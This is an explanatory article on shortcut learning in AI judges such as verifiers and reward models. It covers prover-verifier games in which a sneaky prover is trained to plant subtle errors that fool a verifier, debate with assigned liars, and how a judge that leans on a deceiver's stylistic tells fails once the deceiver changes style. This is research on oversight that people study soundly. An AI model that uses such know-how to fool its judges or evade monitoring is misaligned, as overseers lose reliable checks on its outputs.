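# Shortcut learning in AI judges: why a trained judge picks up a deceiver's habits instead of checking the content

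## What the judge is trained to do, and what counts as a tell

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on a feature that predicts the right output in its training data but not when conditions change. It can happen in AI judges, which are models that score or classify the answers of other models. Developers use judges where human checking is too slow or too hard. Some judges, called verifiers, estimate whether a solution to a problem is correct. Others, called reward models, score answers, and a second model then learns to write answers that score higher.

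Some of the answers a judge evaluates come from a deceiver, a model or person whose task or incentive is to get a false answer accepted. A judge that has learned to reject these answers may be checking their content, or it may be relying on a tell. A tell is a surface feature, such as phrasing, length, hedging or formatting, that marks an answer as coming from a particular deceiver regardless of its content.

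### Two answers about library books

In one school arithmetic problem, a librarian recorded 42 borrowed books yesterday and three times as many today. Today's figure is 126, so the total for both days is 168.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) includes several solutions to this problem by a language model that plays two roles. In the faithful role, it rewrites another model's solution clearly and keeps that model's answer. In the sneaky role, it writes a convincing solution that ends in a wrong answer. After eight rounds of training, the faithful sample opens with "Of course!" and arrives at 168. The sneaky sample opens with "Great!", correctly calculates that 3 × 42 = 126, and gives 126 as the total. Every step in it is true, but it leaves out the addition that should follow.

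These are single samples, so they do not show that either greeting goes with either role. But suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers, 500 correct and 500 with a planted error, and all the answers with errors happen to open with "Great!" while all the correct ones open with "Of course!". A judge that does the addition and a judge that reads only the greeting would both classify all 1,000 correctly. They can also get equal scores when the match is imperfect. If the greeting fits the label in 95 percent of cases, and the judge that does the addition gets 5 percent of cases wrong, both score 950 out of 1,000.

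Once the deceiver changes its greeting, the judge that relies on greetings starts accepting every wrong answer, while the judge that checks the sum does as well as before. Greetings do change during training in Kim and Lee's samples. Before training, the faithful sample opened with "Great" and the sneaky one with "Absolutely!".

### What a training step changes

A judge learns from answers already known to be right or wrong. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers on school mathematics, using labels from an automatic grader that compares a solution's final answer with the known one. Each label shows only whether the final answer is correct, not where a wrong solution went wrong or which feature of the text should have revealed the error. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human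 Feedback* (2025) that the training signal for judges of this type likewise includes only the outcome, not errors in the reasoning.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the judge did on an example. Where the judge sees one answer at a time, the usual choice is the classification loss, or cross-entropy:

$$\ell = -\left[c \log v + (1-c)\log(1-v)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 2.30 for an estimate of 0.9, 0.69 for an estimate of 0.5 and 0.11 for an estimate of 0.1.

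The alternative is to show the judge pairs. The judge gives each answer $y$ to a problem $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that one answer beats the other. The loss for a correct answer $y_c$ and a wrong answer $y_w$ is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_w)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

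The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the correct answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when the wrong answer leads by 2. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding a constant to both doesn't change it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore add a small penalty to keep the scores near zero. Researchers commonly train reward models with this loss on human preferences, using the answer a person chose in place of $y_c$. Kirchner and colleagues used it on correct and incorrect solutions. In preliminary experiments, they found that using cross-entropy instead didn't change the general course of training. Kim and Lee used cross-entropy for a similar purpose.

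Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the judge's parameters $\theta$ a little at a time. Write $d$ for the score gap. One step on one pair, with step size $\eta$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_w)\big)$$

The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ is the prediction error, which is close to 1 when the judge ranks the pair badly and close to 0 when it ranks the pair well. The gradient it multiplies is the direction in parameter space that raises the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one's.

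The effect of a training step is easiest to see in the judge's last layer. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the judge's internal representation of the answer, $r = w \cdot h$. The step changes the weights $w$ in proportion to $h_c - h_w$, the difference between the two answers' representations. Anything the answers share cancels out, so the step changes only the weights on what differs, which in the library example includes both the missing addition and the greeting. The formula doesn't distinguish a feature that bears on the truth from one that merely correlates with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the greeting moves one coordinate of $h$ by 2 and the missing addition moves another by 0.2. Starting from zero weights, the first step gives the greeting ten times as much weight as the addition.

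*When Distance Distracts* (2025) argues that when two response pairs have the same prediction error, a reward model gets a weaker update from the pair whose representations are closer together, because the gradients nearly cancel. A correct and a wrong solution written in identical style and differing in one sum may well be such a pair. That would be unfortunate, because the sum is the only thing the judge could learn from that pair.

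### Frozen judges, co-trained judges and assigned liars

Some judges are frozen, meaning they stay fixed while the answering models train against them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a small, frozen Gemini model scores mathematical solutions and critiques by a stronger Gemini model, and only the stronger model is trained. A frozen judge cannot learn a tell from the models it scores, but it can still have surface preferences from its earlier training, and the answering models can learn to exploit those.

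Tells matter most for co-trained judges, which are trained again on the answering models' new output. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues start the verifier from the same initial weights and train it on a new mixture of solutions, some from the initial model and some from the models of earlier rounds. Then they train the answering model against that verifier. Kim and Lee follow the same pattern and double the weight of each successive round, so the newest answers always make up more than half of the mixture. This keeps the judge up to date with the deceiver's latest tricks, but it also gives the judge a new set of the deceiver's habits to learn every round.

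Both kinds of judge appear in methods that aim to produce honest answers but deliberately set one party to argue for a falsehood. The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate*, in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two agents. The agents state answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. The paper's central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, so the best strategy is to tell the truth. They meant the judge to be a human, but they expected human time to run short and suggested training models to predict the human verdict for most debates.

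In that original game, neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Later experiments often assigned opposing sides, since a debate in which everyone agrees tests nothing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater is instructed to defend one of two opposing statements for three rounds without conceding. If exactly one statement is true, one debater argues for a falsehood from the start. Kenton and colleagues don't assign sides this way, but their critic's reward is one minus the solver's, so the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution is wrong even when it is right.

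The library example uses a prover-verifier game, in which the answering model is the prover and the judge is the verifier. The verifier should have completeness, meaning that it accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions, and soundness, meaning that it rejects wrong solutions from any prover of the same class, however hard that prover tries to get them accepted. Honest mistakes are a poor test of soundness because they aren't designed to fool the verifier. So Kirchner and colleagues also prompt the prover to be sneaky. They instruct it to plant a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out, and they reward it for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

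The drawback is that the assignment ties authorship to the label. If the sneaky prover does its job, its solutions are wrong and the helpful prover's are mostly right, so a judge can lower its loss largely by telling the two provers apart.

### When a tell is a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Ordinary test data (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.) come from the same source as the training data, usually through a random split. Shifted test data (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.) differ from the training data in some systematic way. A rule that merely memorised the training examples fails the ordinary test, a shortcut passes the ordinary test but fails the shifted one, and the intended solution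 passes both.

In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Testing on more pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, the network's accuracy dropped to chance, so it had learned position.

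Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the definition in symbols. Let $\theta^*$ be the intended solution, $\theta_s$ the shortcut, and $L_{in}$ and $L_{out}$ the average loss on data like the training data and on shifted data. Then

$$L_{in}(\theta_s) \approx L_{in}(\theta^*), \qquad L_{out}(\theta_s) \gg L_{out}(\theta^*)$$

A suitable shifted test for the library judge would contain wrong answers that open with "Of course!" and correct ones that open with "Great!". Cases like these, where the tell points to the wrong verdict, are called counterexamples when they appear in the training data. During training, they raise the loss of a judge that relies on the greeting.

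By this definition, a tell is a shortcut only relative to some change, either a new deceiver or new habits in the same one. If neither happens, the judge can rely on the greeting indefinitely. Relying on it is risky in an adversarial game, because the deceiver gets more reward as soon as it drops the greeting.

### Falsehood, intention and identity

A medical case that Geirhos and colleagues report is closer to a judge's situation. A classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned little about pneumonia itself, relying on recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and on how common pneumonia was there. A judge could similarly learn to recognise who wrote an answer and how often that author is wrong. It would then detect a deceiver without detecting errors. This is an analogy from image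 classifiers, not a measurement on judges, though Kirchner and colleagues raise the same possibility for their own verifiers.

Three different properties of an answer are in play, and in a training set they can coincide almost perfectly.

- **Falsehood:** the answer is wrong.
- **Intention to deceive:** whoever produced the answer was trying, or had been told, to get a wrong answer accepted.
- **Identity:** the answer comes from one particular deceiver.

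Kim and Lee's samples illustrate the difference between detecting falsehood, deceptive intent and identity. Before any training, and instructed only to reason step by step, their solver made an ordinary mistake on the library problem and answered 126, the same final answer the sneaky role gave. A judge of falsehood should reject both answers, while a detector of deceptive intent should flag only the sneaky one. A detector of identity would flag whatever the sneaky role writes, including an accidentally correct solution, and would miss a new deceiver with different habits. Intent can also show in the text in ways other than style. For example, the sneaky sample from before training states the correct answer midway, moves on to a wrong one, and ends by boasting that the verifier will be convinced.

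How closely role and correctness overlap depends on the design of the game. In Kim and Lee's version, the faithful role must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and the solver was correct on only 56.9 percent of their test problems. If the two roles supplied equal numbers of answers and every sneaky answer were wrong, a judge that recognised only the role would classify about 78 percent of the answers correctly. The same judge would score 100 percent if every faithful answer were right.

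In all these experiments, the labels mark whether an answer is correct, so the developers want the judge to detect falsehood. Why does a judge so readily learn to recognise the deceiver instead, and under what conditions does it learn to check the answer?

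## How a deceiver's style comes to predict the label

When one party is assigned to deceive, who wrote an answer predicts its label. A habit of style predicts the label too only if the assigned role affects how a party writes.

### One role, two effects

Let $R$ be the role of whoever wrote the answer (honest or deceiver), $C$ whether the answer is correct, and $S$ its style. In the simplest case the role influences both of the others, and nothing else links them:

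$$C \leftarrow R \rightarrow S$$

Changing an answer's style does nothing to its correctness. Swapping "Great!" for "Of course!" won't put back a missing addition. But the style does change the odds that an answer is correct, because it is evidence about the role, and the role is evidence about correctness:

$$P(C \mid S) = \sum_{R} P(C \mid R)\,P(R \mid S)$$

Some invented numbers show how strong this can get. Suppose the honest side and the deceiver each supply 500 answers. The honest side is right 95 percent of the time, the deceiver is wrong 95 percent of the time, and style reveals the role 98 percent of the time. One judge ignores the content, accepts everything in the honest style and rejects the rest. Its verdict is right when it identifies the role and the answer is typical of that role, or when it mistakes the role and the answer happens to be an exception:

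$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$$

The style judge gets 93.2 percent right, compared with 85 percent for a second judge that checks the content. The style judge remains more accurate as long as style reveals the role more than about 89 percent of the time.

Now suppose a new deceiver writes exactly like the honest side. The style judge still judges 93.2 percent of the honest side's answers correctly. But it also accepts 98 percent of the deceiver's answers, nearly all of which are wrong, so it judges only 6.8 percent of the deceiver's answers correctly. Its overall accuracy is 50 percent, no better than chance. The content checker stays at 85 percent, provided the new deceiver's errors are no harder to spot.

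### Why equal numbers of right and wrong answers don't help

Whether a tell predicts the label depends on the balance of correct and wrong answers within each role. A developer might instead balance the training set as a whole, so that half the answers are correct and half are wrong. This stops a judge from scoring well by always giving the same verdict, but it does nothing about the tell. The 1,000 answers above are already balanced this way.

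| Collection | Honest, correct | Honest, wrong | Deceiver, correct | Deceiver, wrong | Accuracy from style alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced overall | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 93.2% |
| Balanced within each role | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

In the second collection, style still reveals the role 98 percent of the time, but the role no longer predicts whether an answer is correct. This requires both roles to give both correct and wrong answers. Kim and Lee's faithful role does give wrong answers, but their sneaky role, when it succeeds, gives no correct ones, so an answer in the sneaky style is still always wrong.

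*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) comes close to this comparison with an experiment on news text. The researchers had Grover, a news-writing language model, answer questions about CNN articles. They marked each answer true or false by hand and trained a detector to pick out the false ones. When the true answers came from people and the false ones from Grover, the detector was right 83 percent of the time. When both came from Grover, it was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for always guessing the more common label. Answer length probably explains some of that 71 percent. A single false statement made an answer count as false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length was right 56 percent of the time. On false answers of ten words or fewer, the detector's accuracy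 fell to 62 percent.

Grover, a 2019 model, was not instructed to lie, and people sorted its answers into true and false afterwards. The experiment therefore held both the author and the author's intention constant, and in that case style carries little information about truth. A model instructed to deceive may well leave stylistic traces that Grover's ordinary errors did not.

### How recognisable language models are

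It is realistic for style to reveal the author about 98 percent of the time when the authors are two different language models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They then fine-tuned a text-embedding model, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, to identify which model wrote a response. On responses held out from training, it picked the right model out of five 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. For pairs of these models, accuracy ranged from 97.2 to 99.9 percent.

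Much of the signal was in ordinary word choice. With punctuation and formatting removed and the words shuffled, accuracy was still 88.9 percent. The first token of a response (a word or part of a word) alone gave about 50 percent accuracy, which makes the greetings in the library example look less contrived. GPT-4o often began with "certainly", while Claude often began by referring back to the text in the prompt.

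Paraphrasing weakens these marks without removing them. Sun and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the responses, and trained new classifiers on the rewritten text. Accuracy was 91.4 percent on paraphrases, 91.8 percent on translations into Chinese and 58.1 percent on one-paragraph summaries. Information about the author therefore survives rewriting, and a classifier trained on the original responses might not work on the rewritten ones. But a co-trained judge is trained again in every round, so it can learn whatever marks survive.

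Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more in a later study with more models and a simpler classifier. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, a basic linear method, to tell eight model families apart. It identified the correct family for 81.4 percent of the original responses and 71.9 percent of full paraphrases. When the researchers also cut the opening and closing words and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy fell to 55.9 percent, still far above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Repeated paraphrasing may reduce accuracy further. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) reports that classifiers had growing difficulty separating human research ideas from model-generated ones as the ideas were repeatedly paraphrased.

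In the prover-verifier games described earlier, a single model starts out in both roles, which should make the judge's task harder. When Sun and colleagues varied only the method of sampling one model's responses, their best accuracy at telling any two methods apart was 59.6 percent, where guessing gets 50. But training can make copies of the same model easier to distinguish. When they fine-tuned one base model twice, once on responses from Llama and once on responses from Gemma, a classifier separated the two resulting models with 98.9 percent accuracy. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and found that the stronger the change, the easier it was to tell the adapted model from the original. Rewarding one role for correct answers and the other for convincing false ones also trains the two roles differently, although neither experiment tested that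 kind of training.

The classifier's accuracy also depends on the task. In the same study, it identified the right family for 95 percent of responses to requests for an argument or advice, but for only 36 percent of responses to rewriting tasks, where the prompt fixes most of the content. A worked arithmetic solution probably leaves less room for habit than a page of advice, so the high figures for open-ended prompts may overstate how easily a judge could recognise a prover in mathematics.

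Like other shortcuts, author marks become less reliable when the texts differ from the training data. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the classifier of Sun and colleagues to identify which of five model families wrote a text, using texts from the oldest of four versions in each family. Its accuracy was 99.6 percent on new texts from those versions, but 72.0 percent on texts from later versions. A change of subject matter alone lowered accuracy only to 95.0 percent, and both changes together lowered it to 65.3 percent. A deceiver that keeps training also becomes, in effect, a later version, so a judge that relies on its earlier marks may lose accuracy too.

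### Marks left by writing to order

An instruction to write something false can itself leave marks in the text, whoever the writer is. In 2018, researchers who build language datasets found such marks in data for a task called natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote three hypotheses about it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false.

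Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0 percent, though without the premise it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3 percent. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9 percent against a baseline of 35.4 percent.

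The workers developed different habits for each label. To write a contradiction, they often used a negation. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". To write something true, they dropped details, such as by changing a dog to an animal. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason. Length also helped predict the label: the median "might be true" hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60 percent of the true ones had seven or fewer. The same worker wrote all three hypotheses for a caption, so these patterns come from the assignment and not from who wrote them.

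Systems that could read the premise seem to have used the same marks. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. Some examples in the second group may be hard for other reasons, so the marks may not explain the whole gap.

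Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came on the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. On SNLI, one of those two, the model scored 69.0 percent against a baseline of 34.3. On three of the five datasets where people had only labelled existing pairs, it did not beat the baseline. Hypotheses can also carry marks of the label when people didn't write them to fit it. On a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from an older language task, the model scored 86.6 percent against a baseline of 65.4.

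Fact verification is closer to what a judge does. In FEVER, a dataset built from Wikipedia, a system receives a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or isn't enough to tell. Annotators made the false claims by altering existing ones. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims alone. It reached 61.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the same label. In the training set, 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 90 percent of the occurrences of "yet to".

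A claim-only model might also do well because it has learned facts about the world. To test this, researchers trained another claim-only model twice, once with pretrained word vectors and once with random ones, which contain no such facts. With the random vectors, accuracy dropped only from 57.3 to 54.1 percent, so most of the model's success came from the claims' phrasing.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) shows how much the evidence adds once a model has the claim's phrasing. On the version of FEVER with only "supports" and "refutes" labels, a model that saw just the claim scored 79.1 percent, and one that also saw the evidence scored 92.2 percent. The evidence helps a good deal, but a model can get most of the labels right without it.

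Text that language models write to order also contains patterns that predict the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the hypothesis-only test on inference data from three language models, and the classifiers again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that the models share some of these patterns. A shared pattern could therefore still predict the label if the deceiver is replaced by a similar language model.

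### What dataset builders changed

In a multiple-choice test, knowing who wrote an answer can be enough to tell whether it is right. In the Story Cloze task, a system reads a four-sentence story and picks one of two endings. As Poliak and colleagues recount, a 2017 system achieved the best result of its time by ignoring the story and comparing the writing style of the two endings. *SWAG* (2018) and its successor *HellaSwag* (2019) used machine-written wrong endings, and the right endings in SWAG are real video captions. A system that could recognise machine text could choose correctly from the endings alone, without knowing what usually happens next.

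Both datasets therefore use adversarial filtering. For each item, the generator writes a large pool of wrong endings, 1,023 of them in SWAG. The builders split the data at random and train classifiers on one part to separate real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replace the generated endings that the classifiers spot easily with harder ones from the pool. They repeat this with new splits, which in SWAG cut the 1,023 candidates to nine. People then check the remaining endings and remove any that could pass for a right one. *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation* (2021) describes the aim as a set of wrong endings with stylistic features similar to those of the human-written ones. The filter can only remove marks of generated text that its own classifiers can detect, so a stronger model may still find others.

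Deleting the easy examples can backfire. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word then appears mostly in the other two classes and starts to predict them. They suggest balancing the marks across the labels, which is the same remedy as having each role supply both kinds of answer.

Schuster and colleagues wrote new test cases by hand for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, so that a claim's wording alone would not help predict its label. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second evidence stating a contrary fact. For example, one original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence agrees. In the new pair, he is American in both sentences. Pairing each claim with the other's evidence gives two refuted cases, so each claim is supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by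 the other. On the new pairs, where guessing gets 50 percent, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 to 58.3 percent, even though it was given the evidence. The leading system in the FEVER competition fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent.

They used the 956 resulting pairs only for testing, because writing enough for training would have cost too much. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a later dataset, VitaminC, that applies a similar idea to evidence by pairing nearly identical passages, one of which supports a claim while the other contradicts it. *HypoNLI* (2020) notes that adversarial filtering and repeated rounds of annotation also make inference datasets slower and more expensive to build.

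### Is it wrong to use the tell?

A judge that uses a tell is arguably doing nothing wrong. Its task is to estimate whether an answer is correct, and style is evidence about that. As long as the deceiver stays the same, the best possible predictor would use the tell too.

In the worked example, it would do so to a surprising degree. Suppose a predictor has both the style and the result of the 85 percent content check, and the check's mistakes have nothing to do with style. When an answer is in the honest style and passes the check, the probability that it is correct is 98.7 percent. When it is in the honest style but the check finds an error, the probability is

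$$\frac{0.932 \times 0.15}{0.932 \times 0.15 + 0.068 \times 0.85} \approx 0.71$$

The best verdict is still to accept an answer that lacks the deceiver's style but fails the content check, and to reject one that has the style but passes. The ideal predictor therefore gives the same verdict as the style judge on every answer, and the content check affects only the predictor's confidence.

This reasoning is sound for one particular deceiver. When the new deceiver uses the honest style, the predictor accepts answers that its own check has flagged, and its accuracy drops to 50 percent, as the style judge's does. The check alone would still have been right 85 percent of the time.

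The objection therefore holds only while the deceiver keeps its habits and honest answers don't share them. Honest answers may well share them when honest people use the same tools. Schuster and colleagues make this point about news. A detector of machine text works against false stories only if nobody uses a language model to write true ones, because it rejects those as well.

Even with a stable deceiver, learning to check the content lowers a judge's training loss, because the cross-entropy loss depends on the judge's confidence as well as its verdict. In the worked example, learning the content check lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.42 for a judge with no other information, but only from 0.25 to 0.17 for a judge that already uses the deceiver's style. The second reduction is a little over a quarter of the first.

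## Why gradient descent learns the easier feature first

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the judge's current weights, without comparing the losses that different rules would eventually reach. The slope depends on how strongly a feature registers in the judge as well as on how often the feature is right, so training can favor an easier feature even though a judge that also checks the content has a lower loss.

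### A judge with two weights

The simplest trainable judge is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. Give it one tell and one content feature. Each feature $x_j$ is +1 when it points to a correct answer and −1 when it points to a wrong one, and the label $y$ uses the same coding. A feature also has a strength $a_j$, the size of the number with which it enters the judge, and a predictivity $p_j$, the share of training examples in which it gives the right label. The score is

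$$r = w_t a_t x_t + w_c a_c x_c$$

and the cross-entropy loss in this coding is $\log(1+e^{-yr})$. A gradient step on one example changes a weight by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,\sigma(-yr)\,y\,a_j x_j$$

The factor $\sigma(-yr)$ is the prediction error, and it sets how hard the example pulls on the weights. At zero weights it is ½ for every example. The product $y x_j$ is +1 when the feature is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is $2p_j - 1$, and the weight starts growing at a rate of $\tfrac12 a_j(2p_j-1)$. The feature's contribution to the score is $u_j = a_j w_j$, which starts growing at

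$$\tfrac12\,a_j^2\,(2p_j-1)$$

Strength counts twice because a stronger feature produces a larger gradient, and each unit of its weight then moves the score further.

Suppose a tell has strength 3 and is right 85 percent of the time, while a content feature has strength 1 and is right 95 percent of the time. The tell's contribution initially grows at a rate of ½ × 9 × 0.7 = 3.15, and the content feature's at ½ × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45. The tell's contribution therefore starts out growing seven times as fast, even though the tell is less reliable.

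As the judge relies more on the tell, it learns the content feature more slowly, an effect called gradient starvation. Once the tell contributes 3 to the score, an example it gets right produces a gradient on the score of size 0.047 instead of 0.5, while an example it gets wrong produces one of size 0.953. The examples that the tell already fits therefore add very little to what the judge learns about the content feature, even though the feature is present in them too.

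The examples that a tell gets wrong limit how far this goes. A tell on its own stops growing at $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the pull from the examples it gets right balances the pull from those it gets wrong. The average pull per example is then $2p(1-p)$. If the two features make their mistakes independently, the content feature's growth rate falls in proportion to this average.

| Tell's predictivity | Contribution where the tell stops | Average pull | Content feature's growth rate |
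|---|---|---|---|
| No tell learned yet | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 85% | 1.7 | 0.255 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 100% | never stops | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

The tell that fits 85 percent of examples therefore only halves the content feature's growth. A tell has to fit nearly every example to all but stop that growth. The contribution of a tell that fits 95 percent of examples stops growing at about 3.

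This example shows only the order in which a linear model learns the features. With unlimited data and training, the tell's contribution settles at 1.7 and the content feature's at 2.9, regardless of the features' strength. The finished judge therefore follows the content whenever the two disagree. If time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the tell's contribution passes 1 after about half a unit, but the content feature's contribution overtakes it only after seven or eight. If training stops before then, the judge still follows the tell.

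### The same condition in a wide network

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar condition for neural networks. They call the feature that bears on the label the core feature and the one that merely correlates with it the spurious feature. Let $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ be their strengths, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The network learns the spurious feature faster at the start if

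$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$$

This is the comparison from the two-weight judge, with $\beta$ in place of $a^2$ and a core feature that always agrees with the label. Rearranged, the condition is $\alpha > \tfrac12(1+\beta^c/\beta^s)$. If $\beta^s$ is nine times $\beta^c$, the network learns the spurious feature first even when that feature agrees with the label in only 56 percent of examples. If the spurious feature is no stronger than the core feature, the condition never holds.

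The proof assumes a network so wide that its weights barely move during training (the neural tangent kernel regime), so it behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of features. The proof also assumes data from a simple statistical model (a spiked covariance model) in which the core and spurious parts separate cleanly. The conclusion covers only an initial stretch of training, when the expected loss is below 0.69, the value for a coin toss, on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and above 0.69 on examples where it disagrees.

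Fazla and Hashemi also trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They tracked the network's scores for landbirds on land, and for the bird and the background separately. The background scores settled much earlier than the bird scores. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave strength undefined and treat it as an unknown quantity, so the condition explains such results better than it predicts them.

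### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built datasets that vary availability while holding predictivity fixed, so that they could measure how strongly availability affects what a network learns.

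Each example in their datasets starts from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Both come from bell curves centred on one side of zero for one class and on the other side for the other class. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and the distance between the centres sets how often the guess is right. The researchers then multiply each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor $\alpha$, and add the results:

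$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity. Nesting lowers a feature's availability in another way, by passing the feature through several random nonlinear layers that a network has to undo to recover it.

Some use of the shortcut is right, because the two numbers are correlated and both carry information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best possible classifier. They present 900 probes that cover all combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ evenly, record each verdict $\hat y_i$, and compute

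$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

Reliance is +1 when the verdicts follow only the shortcut and −1 when they follow only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the best classifier's reliance. In one plotted example, a trained network has a shortcut bias of 0.53.

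In the main experiments, networks trained on 3,200 examples with a core feature that was right 90 percent of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, the networks relied on it more than they should have. When it was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias toward the shortcut grew with network depth in a test where the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time and had 64 times the amplification. The bias was also larger in networks with nonlinear units than in otherwise identical linear ones, which stayed close to the best classifier. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

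They explain the difference with the same wide-network approximation that Fazla and Hashemi use. In a linear network, the learned function has a single component, a weighted sum of the two features. In their analysis, changing a feature's availability only multiplies this function by a constant, which changes no verdict. A network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, learns a function with two components. Changing a feature's availability alters their proportions and therefore the function itself. The ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$ is the distance from the centre of a class to the boundary, which rises with predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one.

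Predictivities of 85 and 95 percent correspond to $\mu$ of 1.04 and 1.64, so a tell at 85 percent would need only about 1.6 times the availability of a content feature at 95 percent. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size in practice. It covers networks with one hidden layer, assumes little variation within each class, and replaces the exact kernel with a quadratic approximation.

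Availability had a similar effect in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. When they made one shape larger, the network relied on it more, even when its colour was less predictive. On the Waterbirds dataset, they fixed the bird's predictivity at 99 percent and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Accuracy recovered when they made the bird larger, removed patches of background or took out the background's colour.

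### Simplicity bias

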